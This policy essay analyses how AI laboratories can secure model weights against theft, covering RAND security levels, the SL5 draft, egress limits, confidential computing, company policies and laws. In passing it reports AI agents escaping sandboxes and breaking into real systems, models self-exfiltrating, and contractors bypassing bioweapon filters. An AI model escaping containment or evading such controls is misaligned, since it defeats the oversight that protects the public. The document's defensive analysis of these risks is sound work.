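Logging helps if the records go to someone the executive doesn't control. Anthropic intends the AI systems that search its central logs to look for worrying behaviour by people as well as by models. An executive who could edit the logs, or retrain the models that read them, could mostly avoid detection. The laboratory would need to give a copy of the logs to its board or an outside body. The recipient would then become another target for thieves, although logs are much less valuable than weights.

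Outside review is meant to catch what insiders miss or hide. Anthropic requires it when a risk report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic also promises to show its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. These measures constrain executives, but a reviewer working from a report can't find a model the report leaves out. The chief executive and one other officer also make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, except in certain cases that need approval from the board and the trust.

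METR has called on companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face case came close to this, but OpenAI chose the dates. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also criticised the investigation's very restrictive terms of access, and wanted investigators to have the kind of freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

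The law does not yet fully protect against these threats. Transformer reports that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of the risks from internal use, but these can stay private and don't have to meet any minimum standard. A single adviser reviews them, and the state can't order a company to change anything. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but these will only check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company could pass by following a weak plan written by its executives.

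## Can the recommended security be reached, and what does it cost?

A well-funded laboratory could probably reach SL3 in about a year. To reach SL4, it would have to reorganise its data centres and much of its daily work around protecting the weights. SL5 requires buildings, chips and staff vetting that AI companies don't yet have. The people drafting an SL5 standard hope it will be ready for use by 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. How much these measures would slow research is the least certain part, and Anthropic has only recently begun to measure it.

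### SL3: familiar measures, applied everywhere

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the 2024 outline into a full standard, with 262 security controls against 31 attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. Many of the catalogue's requirements leave details for the organisation to decide. For example, one requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organisation chooses which actions. Copying the weights would be an obvious choice for an AI laboratory.

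RAND designed the standard so that a company could put it in place step by step within six to 12 months. A company starting from nothing would have to introduce between 22 and 44 controls a month. Leading laboratories already have many of these controls, so they would have fewer to add. The timeline is RAND's target, not a record of how long any company took.

Most of the measures are familiar. RAND's 2024 list for SL3 includes dedicated machines for the weights, decoy systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and an elite outside team that tries to break in with full knowledge of the design. The difficulty is covering every route an attacker could take. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. Attackers got in through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years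 earlier. A laboratory aiming for SL3 therefore has to guard against attacks through its employees' homes and all its suppliers, including, according to RAND, the suppliers of its air conditioners.

### SL4: reorganising around the weights

Besides the isolated weights and hardened data centres that Google DeepMind mentions, RAND's list for SL4 includes:

- specialised hardware for every connection between the weights and the outside
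- a compulsory delay before sensitive actions, so that someone can review them
- an audit of the source code behind all the hardware in staff devices
- a ban on unauthorised devices, and occasional tests of employees' integrity
- a security team that can find unknown software flaws itself and regularly tries to steal the weights

The ban on devices makes sense given what states have done with phones. RAND cites an attack in which someone infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a computer security company.

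Some of RAND's recommendations concern how the company is run. RAND wants it to vet its investors, let its security team refuse compromises with other departments, and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. A company in a close race with competitors could buy all the recommended hardware and still find it impossible to put preventing leaks first.

No single obstacle makes SL4 unreachable, and RAND's warning about SL5 did not extend to it. But a laboratory that rents its data centres needs the owner's help to rewire them. RAND also asked for confidential computing only "when available", so in 2024 a laboratory could have completed the SL4 list without one of the list's most important protections.

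### SL5: a laboratory cut off from the internet

In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using ordinary products and practices. It thought SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. It also wanted engineers to develop a new kind of tamper-resistant device that could run a model without exposing the weights. Banks use similar devices to protect encryption keys.

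The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since tried to work out what a laboratory would need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, written mainly for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. It covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, and leaves many others for later versions. The group thanks security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, for their help, but notes that this doesn't mean they endorse the draft.

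The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet, which can link several offices and data centres over encrypted lines. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the model and the few programs that have to read its weights. Automated research would work roughly like this:

1. The model, running in an enclave, plans an experiment and writes the code.
2. The code leaves the enclave through a narrow connection.
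3. A confined computer on the outer network runs the experiment without access to the weights.
4. The results go back to the model.
5. If the experiment suggests a better way to train the model, the laboratory tests, reviews and signs the new training code before it enters an enclave.

The rooms would resemble those where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They would have interlocking doors, almost no windows, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two vetted people would have to be present at all times. The racks that hold the model would need shielding that weakens escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion, because a skilled eavesdropper can recover information from those signals.

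#### What the draft leaves unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, since it can only use sources lawfully open to it. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor people. The researchers want the laboratory to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on its models, but say the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance lines from a state, so enclaves can't connect to each other directly, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

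The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and it has no measures specifically against misaligned models. Isolation can also fail through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment at another company let them reach the internet.

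The most important limit may be that the protected network cannot serve customers. A laboratory could use the design for an automated researcher that it kept in-house. If it also sold access to the same model, it would have to keep another copy of the weights on systems the public could reach, and a thief would target that copy instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect in-house research to become worth more than sales to customers. If they are right, a laboratory might accept this limit even though it could not sell its best product.

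#### Who thinks SL5 is possible

In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the draft's lead author, said the task force wanted laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner, because she thought the work needed to happen in one to two. The draft now gives a target of 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group is building mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories. Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States treat the work as a national project, which fits RAND's view that companies can't do it alone.

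Anthropic was less hopeful. It said in May 2026 that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Each side's position suits its interests, since the task force exists to make SL5 possible, while Anthropic would have to pay for it and work under it. But neither expects a working SL5 laboratory by the end of 2027.

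### How three of the defences work

#### Approval by more than one person

A laboratory can arrange its systems so that no one person can copy the weights. In the strongest version, it encrypts the weights and splits the key among several people, so that one person's part is useless without another's. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the people approving any operation on the weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff.

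Two-person approval stops a lone thief or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, but not two people working together or an attacker who controls two accounts. A more ordinary danger is that the second person approves without looking. If AI agents launched 10,000 jobs a day and a person spent two minutes checking each one, the checks would take 42 people a full working day, and they would soon start to skim. Two-person approval therefore suits rare actions, such as moving the weights, much better than daily research. The SL5 draft partly avoids the problem by letting experimental code run outside the enclaves without a full human review.

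#### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are usually far larger than anything else that has to leave the machines that hold them, so a laboratory can slow their theft by putting a hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't exceed that limit. At one gigabyte a day, one terabyte of weights would take about 1,000 days to send out, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

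RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave a laboratory's systems. Some thought such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Which view is right depends on how much the laboratory has to send, and automated research could involve sending a lot. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, it produces about 17 megabytes a day, so a limit of one gigabyte a day would be enough for about 58 copies. A laboratory that ran 10,000 copies and sent out everything they wrote would need a limit of about 173 gigabytes a day.

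| Situation | Data allowed out each day | Time to copy one terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1 GB | 1,000 days |
| Thief takes a less precise version, a quarter of the size | 1 GB | 250 days |
| Thief takes a different fifth from each of five enclaves | 1 GB from each | 200 days |
| 10,000 AI researchers; a tenth of their output leaves | 17 GB | 58 days |
| 10,000 AI researchers; all their output leaves | 173 GB | 6 days |

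These times are minimums, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for the laboratory's own data and would be noticed. But the last two rows show that the defence weakens when the laboratory starts to automate its research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its conclusions. The model could also send out brief plans for less capable models to turn into code. Larger models also help, because a ten-terabyte file takes ten times as long to copy as a one-terabyte file.

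The draft leaves each laboratory to work out the limit from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The limit does not protect the encrypted disks that carry large transfers between sites, and a thief who had the key could steal one. It also does not protect algorithmic insights, which can fit in a paragraph.

#### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a file in storage and on the network, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. An intruder who controls the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this:

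1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it records which software it is running and signs the record with its key.
3. A separate computer checks the signature and the software, and only then sends the chip what it needs to decrypt the weights.
4. The chip decrypts them in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and encrypts any data before it leaves.

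With confidential computing, even an administrator of the machine would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that this was the right next step, but the technology wasn't ready for everyday use. The work was still unfinished in 2026, when more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing as the field's fourth most important priority and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and benefits more directly from the paper's recommendations on testing and audits than from those on chips.

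Current chips don't fully protect a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host machine's main processor for part of their isolation, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip, which a spy on the data centre's staff might carry out.

A subtler attack uses only approved software. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, another rearrange it, and a third output it. Each is harmless alone, but together they leak the weights. To prevent this, a chip could block any sequence of operations the laboratory had not approved, or the laboratory could merge many operations into one program and check it thoroughly. Nobody knows yet whether either method would work for everything a laboratory does with its weights.

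### Where the companies stand

Outsiders have little information for judging how well AI companies protect their model weights. Anthropic discloses more than most, and its February 2026 risk report has about two pages on the security of its weights, judging by its contents list. The company withholds many details to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but means readers can't check much. *Frontier safety frameworks* add little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic's earlier policy for describing only vaguely how much effort should go into security and for setting no measurable standard for the result.

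In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She called this her own estimate and noted that companies don't publish the information. Her estimate roughly matches the timetable assumed in *AI 2027*, but both could easily rely on the same sources.

The main security goal in Anthropic's public roadmap is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements across the company by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. It also has two "moonshot" research projects on security.

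The first project is a mock research environment with extreme security. Anthropic started it in April 2026, but in May postponed the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the general improvements instead. By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and run its usual work in them to see how much productivity suffered, but it had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which goes further than its doubts in May might have suggested.

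The second project checks that the text leaving Anthropic's servers came from a particular set of weights. That makes it harder to tamper with the model unnoticed. It could also make theft harder, because an intruder hiding stolen data in the model's answers has to change them. Anthropic is running a prototype on live traffic and now signs all tokens that pass between its internal systems.

Both projects are serious, but a prototype is far from a laboratory where thousands of people can work. The security may also come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could cross its threshold for automated research in early 2027, several months before the deadline for its main security goal. METR thinks it is plausible that they crossed it in July 2026.

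### What the record of thefts shows

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. It presumably didn't count the Meta and Mistral models that got out in 2023 and 2024, since the headlines RAND cites call both leaks. None of the security failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 included a confirmed theft of weights.

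The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a near miss of this kind. A few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the gap the same day, but it heard through an outside tip, after the gap had been open for several weeks.

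A clean public record offers little reassurance, because there are good reasons to think victims don't usually notice thefts and report them. A thief leaves the original in place, a state that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers a theft may not want to tell its customers. Companies can also overlook large problems in their own systems. OpenAI took eight weeks to connect its agents' first internet access with the Hugging Face break-in, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse.

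Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would know by now if it had. The absence of any report should then lower the first figure only to 44 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the chance of the public knowing were 90 per cent instead, the first figure should fall to 9 per cent. How much the absence of reports should reassure anyone therefore depends almost entirely on how often thefts become public, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good data on that.

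### What strong security costs

A laboratory would mostly need money and effort to reach SL3. At SL4, according to RAND, the compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency become significantly larger. RAND's experts argued most about the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity and collaboration, and they gave very different estimates of how burdensome these would be.

The SL5 draft would slow experiments because it bars everyone from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave. A researcher who now changes one line and sees the result in a minute would have to submit the change for testing and signing. If that took a day, someone who tries ten ideas a day could try only one, unless they prepared all ten in advance. People who study the inner workings of models would be slowed more than most because they need direct access to the weights, and much of their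 work is safety research. Automated researchers might be slowed less, since they can prepare hundreds of experiments at once and run most of them outside the enclave.

In *Security*, Thiergart said that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would have a "prohibitive" cost for AI companies. She thought government clearances were too slow for the industry, and noted that a large share of its technical staff are not American citizens. Companies can't replace these people. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. The draft tries to work within these limits by letting people work from secure offices in cities and by setting up a private vetting system, but it expresses the least confidence that these measures would stop a state.

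**Special hardware.** Shielded rooms and racks cost money, but the loss of flexibility may matter more. A laboratory that can't train a model across several data centres has to fit the whole training run into one, even if it has idle chips elsewhere.

There are few figures for the burden of the recommended security. OpenAI's monitoring needs 20 per cent more computing, but it is only one measure and was not designed to stop a state. Most of Anthropic's work on the mock environment went into measuring lost productivity, but its October update gives no number. Publishing that figure would be among the most useful things Anthropic could do for this debate.

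Until then, we can at least use the invented figures from earlier to illustrate how large a slowdown might be worth accepting. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the year's chance of theft by 20 percentage points, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. SL4 then saves 1.2 months of lead on average (0.2 × 6). A 10 per cent slowdown also sets the developer back 1.2 months over a year. A developer that cared only about its lead would therefore reject SL4 if it slowed research by more than 10 per cent. It should accept a larger slowdown if it also counts the harm a thief could do to everyone else.

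That difference is an argument for public funding. *AI Security Priorities* calls for governments to help pay for measures that no company could justify commercially. Gekker and colleagues list such partnerships among the ten most important priorities.

### Why the work has to start years ahead

A company that started working towards RAND's SL3 standard on 25 August 2026, the day it was published, would finish between late February and late August 2027. It might therefore not reach even SL3 before the arrival of the first model that Anthropic thinks might need roughly SL4.

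Chips take much longer because their security features must be designed in before manufacturing begins, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop. A laboratory that waits until the chips are on sale can choose only from the features manufacturers included. Shielding is also much easier to build into a new data centre than to add to one full of running machines, so companies now building at record speed are also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how secure their models can be in 2029.

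The task force proposes that a laboratory start now on the parts of SL5 that take longest to build, let its researchers work normally in the meantime, and switch over within six months of deciding that it needs SL5. This postpones most of the slowdown in research, which should make the plan easier to accept. But the laboratory might recognise late that it had crossed the threshold. If it noticed after four months, as may have happened at Anthropic, and then took the full six months to switch, its most valuable model would go ten months without the protection meant for it.

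RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level properly before they spend much on the next. But it says a company that has to climb several levels in a few years should start on the slowest measures for the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones. Any laboratory that expects to automate its research this decade is in that position. Waiting also gives intelligence agencies time to place a recruit on its staff or a tampered component in its data centre, which later security measures may never detect.

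## Does strong security help if other developers do not adopt it?

Even if one company protects its weights well, a thief may be able to steal an equivalent model from a competitor. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It expects all its recommended security levels to be "of limited social utility" if only some developers adopt them.

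Suppose four laboratories hold equivalent models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. A thief needs only one copy, so the risk to everyone else is the chance of at least one theft, which is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If one laboratory cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 28 per cent. If all four do so, it falls to 4 per cent.

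On these numbers, acting alone seems to help, though less than one would hope. The first laboratory to improve its security removes 6.6 percentage points of risk and the last removes 8.7, so going first is about three-quarters as useful as going last. The case for waiting is stronger if thieves can choose their targets. A state that wants an automated researcher, and doesn't care whose, will give up on the well-guarded laboratory and try the others. If it makes four attempts a year and aims them all at laboratories with weak security, the risk doesn't fall until the last laboratory has improved its security.

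| Laboratories with strong security | Chance of at least one theft, if the thief tries each laboratory once | Chance of at least one theft, if the thief avoids strong security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 34% |
| One | 28% | 34% |
| Two | 21% | 34% |
| Three | 13% | 34% |
| All four | 4% | 4% |

The truth is probably between the two columns. A state may already have a recruit inside one particular company, and four attempts at the same laboratory are easier to notice than one attempt at each of four laboratories. But Google DeepMind's warning makes most sense if thieves switch targets.

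Getting the whole field to agree would be difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six companies, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu, that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. However, these companies would not all have to adopt SL4 at once, because a laboratory whose models can't yet automate research has nothing equivalent to steal. At first, only two or three companies might need it.

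### When acting alone still helps

Suppose one laboratory develops a model that can automate AI research six months before the other three do. During those months, a thief who fails there can't steal an equivalent model elsewhere. Strong security at that laboratory would cut the chance of a theft in that period by nine-tenths, from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The same improvement reduced the chance by only about a fifth when all four laboratories had equivalent models and the thief tried each of them once. A developer that is well ahead therefore has a good reason to adopt SL4 whatever its competitors do, at least until they catch up.

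Some attackers can't switch to another laboratory. A model that fails to copy itself out of its developer's servers can't try again from a competitor's, and an angry employee usually has access to only one company's weights. For self-exfiltration and lone insiders, the middle column of the table is more accurate, and each laboratory that improves its security removes a fair amount of risk even if the others do nothing.

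One developer's work can also make strong security easier for others to adopt. Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying for policy. If its prototype research environment slowed staff by only a few per cent, competitors would find it harder to dismiss SL4 as impractical. Sharing the environment's design as well as this result would help more.

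### What Google DeepMind accepts from itself

Google DeepMind's rules say it may use weaker security than the recommended level if its security matches that of other developers. This exception covers models that can automate AI research as well as models that help with weapons or hacking.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what has happened to the other models. If a competitor has already published equivalent weights, guarding another copy protects almost nothing. But if the competitor has only guarded its weights badly, they may never be stolen. Suppose two laboratories have equivalent models and the first has a 10 per cent chance of having its copy stolen. If the second keeps its own risk at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is 11 per cent, but if it relaxes its security to match the first, the chance rises to 19 per cent. The clause would allow the second laboratory to add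 those eight percentage points of risk and still follow its policy.

Google DeepMind also says it may lower a recommended level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". "Publicly available" could mean that anyone can download the models or that anyone can pay to use them. The argument is sound for downloadable models, but for paid ones it has the same weakness as the matching clause, because their weights may still be secret.

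Google DeepMind's exception for publishing weights, when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, also covers automated researchers. This is odd given the warning that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic, since publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, including anyone who would have stolen them. The exception would make sense years later, when defences had improved or equally capable models were already publicly available. But Google DeepMind doesn't limit it to those cases or describe how it would weigh the benefits against the risks.

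### What Anthropic promises, and when

Anthropic was responding to the same problem when it moved SL4 into its recommendations for the whole industry in February 2026. Until then, its policy was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did.

When Anthropic announced the change, it said it had been able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, which made it hard to persuade others to take costly precautions. It also blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness.

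Anthropic retained some promises that depend on its competitors. The promise about better safeguards is general, while the others apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it still has a significant lead |
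| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It is in a close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the other promises do not cover |

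In the four-laboratory example, suppose Anthropic is deciding whether to improve its security. If the other three laboratories already have strong security, Anthropic's rule requires it to match them, which cuts the chance of a theft from 13 to 4 per cent, or from 34 to 4 per cent if thieves avoid strong security. If only two of the three have strong security, the rule does not require Anthropic to delay. Improving would then cut the chance from 21 to 13 per cent if thieves don't switch targets, and would achieve nothing if they do. The rule therefore makes sense if thieves go wherever security is weakest. If they don't, Anthropic can follow it and still pass up a reduction in risk nearly as large as the one the rule requires.

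A close race with a careless competitor also seems the most likely of the four situations, because several companies have models of similar ability and only one of them needs to have weak security. Even if they all had excellent security, Anthropic might not be able to confirm it, because companies publish little about how they protect their weights. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

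Anthropic's recommendation on SL4 also depends on who has joined a credible industry-wide safety regime, because members need not treat each other as threats. This makes some sense, since a member that stole a model would have to guard and test it as carefully as its owner did. If every major power joined, the remaining thieves would be criminals and minor states, and a developer might manage with less than SL4. But if one leading state stayed out, developers would still have to defend against it, so a regime limited to American companies would do little to reduce the security they need.

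### Is it reasonable to wait for competitors?

Anthropic's defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A company that is six months ahead and stops for a year will end up six months behind a competitor that continues at the same pace.

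Strong security might only slow a company's research, though, rather than stop it. If SL4 slowed research by 10 per cent, a six-month lead would last five years against a competitor working at the company's old pace, and at 30 per cent it would last 20 months. The argument for going without strong security is much stronger for a company that has reached the threshold before its security is ready, because it would then have to choose between pausing its research and carrying on with weaker protection. A company can partly avoid that choice by starting work on security early.

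Weak security can also let the least careful developer take the lead. If a company keeps working at full speed to stay ahead of a reckless rival, and that rival then steals its weights, the company has caused the outcome it was trying to prevent. The worry about falling behind is therefore a better reason to continue without some other safeguards than to continue without protection against theft.

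*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, is mostly sympathetic to the change. Both work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, but write for themselves. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its commitment to pause and honour it, keep it and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises nobody will follow. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

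The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that before the 2026 change, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and would lower them if competitors fell short, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

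This difference matters even though both policies lead to the same outcome if everyone behaves the same way. A company that invokes an escape clause must announce that it is lowering its standards, an embarrassment it avoids if it never adopts the higher standard. Under the old policy, Anthropic would also have had to press the American government to act. Williams and Freund argue that the pause itself would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction.

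A counterargument applies especially to AI research. If crossing a threshold forces a company to implement SL4 security or stop work, the company has a strong incentive to decide that its model has not crossed it. Whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research depends heavily on the company's own judgement, so that incentive could do real damage. Anthropic's new policy makes it easier to be candid about this. The company must also state in its risk reports whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If it relies mainly on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

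Williams and Freund mainly worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments, without producing reports like its new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how this could spread. When each company measures its risk against its competitors', one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. The paper's examples are Anthropic's old escape clause, Google DeepMind's comparisons with widely available models, and Meta's threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat. It also notes the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

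For the study, SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so unusually strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

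The researchers scored written commitments rather than actual security, so a company with excellent security and a vague document would score badly. They assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the split. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. The finding on outside checks is more useful for the problem of collective action, because companies that promise to match each other's security need some way to verify it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial process for having outsiders verify their protection of weights, and each scored just 25 per cent for it.

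Williams and Freund also argue that, if Anthropic is right about the collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic itself says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. A law could also solve the problem shown in the table if it covered all four laboratories and set a high enough standard.

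### What the law requires

As of December 2026, Europe and several American states have laws on the most capable models, but these laws mostly let developers choose their own level of security.

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice or show in another way that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

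A company that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The code does not specify a RAND security level. A company with a model that can automate AI research would find it hard to argue that states would not be interested, so its goal should in practice include them, but the company makes that judgement first. It can also introduce the protections in stages as its models improve.

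The code treats self-exfiltration as an insider threat. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists four measures that the code requires against insiders: background checks for people who might get access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report threats, checks of training data for tampering, and sandboxes around models to make self-exfiltration less likely. RAND's scale does not address self-exfiltration directly. Sandboxes alone are not enough, since OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026. The code also calls for regular independent security reviews, which might find such a hole before a model does.

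The code does not require a company to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If downloadable models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, the duty to protect a model could lapse within months of its release. The AI Act also may not cover an automated researcher that a company uses only in its own laboratory, because the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market.

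In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the act gives fairly little attention to malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive cybersecurity. They worry that the code gives companies so much discretion that its limits on AI agents could become weak, and that governments lack the expertise and money to enforce the rules.

The American state laws rely even more on what companies write for themselves:

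- **California.** Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as one.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
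- **Illinois.** Senate Bill 315 adds outside audits of compliance from 2028.

A $1 million fine would not persuade a company to spend billions on SL4, though the publicity might. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Google DeepMind could follow its framework while protecting an automated researcher no better than its competitors do. California probably could not enforce Anthropic's recommendation of SL4, because the company addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

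None of these laws appears to require stronger security for AI research capability than for other dangerous capabilities. The European code comes closest, because an appendix lists the ability to automate AI research among many capabilities that can be a source of serious risk, so companies that sign must take it into account. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Automated research could contribute to all four, and a careful company would choose its security accordingly, but a company could follow the code without treating its automated researcher as a special case.

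### The case for publishing the weights

Some developers think the most capable models should be open to everyone rather than guarded. Once a company publishes a model's weights, researchers anywhere can study it without asking permission. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a small country can build on it without fearing that a foreign supplier will cut it off. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. These arguments are strong for most of today's models, and publishing one adds little danger when similar models are already available.

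The argument about power is the most relevant to automated research, because strict security could leave a single company or government with sole use of the model. Publishing the weights would at least prevent that.

However, it would not spread the power very evenly, because rapid progress also takes a large data centre. Under the square-root rule from the earlier examples, a group with a ten-thousandth of the leading laboratory's computing power would progress 1 per cent as fast. The largest companies and the states with the most chips would benefit most, and they are also the thieves that SL4 is meant to stop. A university would gain a very useful research assistant but would not become a serious competitor.

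Publishing a model's weights, like having them stolen, would make it much harder to slow AI development. Even if two governments agreed that their companies would pause together, they could not recall the weights once thousands of people had copied them.

Outsiders can scrutinize a model without the company publishing it. The European code asks companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions on the market, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies can provide this access through an API, on their own hardware, or by publishing the model. Access without publication serves researchers fairly well, though the company still chooses who gets it. It doesn't address the concerns of people who object to depending on the company at all.

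The case for open weights does not refute the argument for guarding the first models that can automate AI research. It is a good reason to guard them less closely once equally capable models are freely available. It is also a reason to share the benefits of such models, and the power to oversee them, more widely than strict security alone would.

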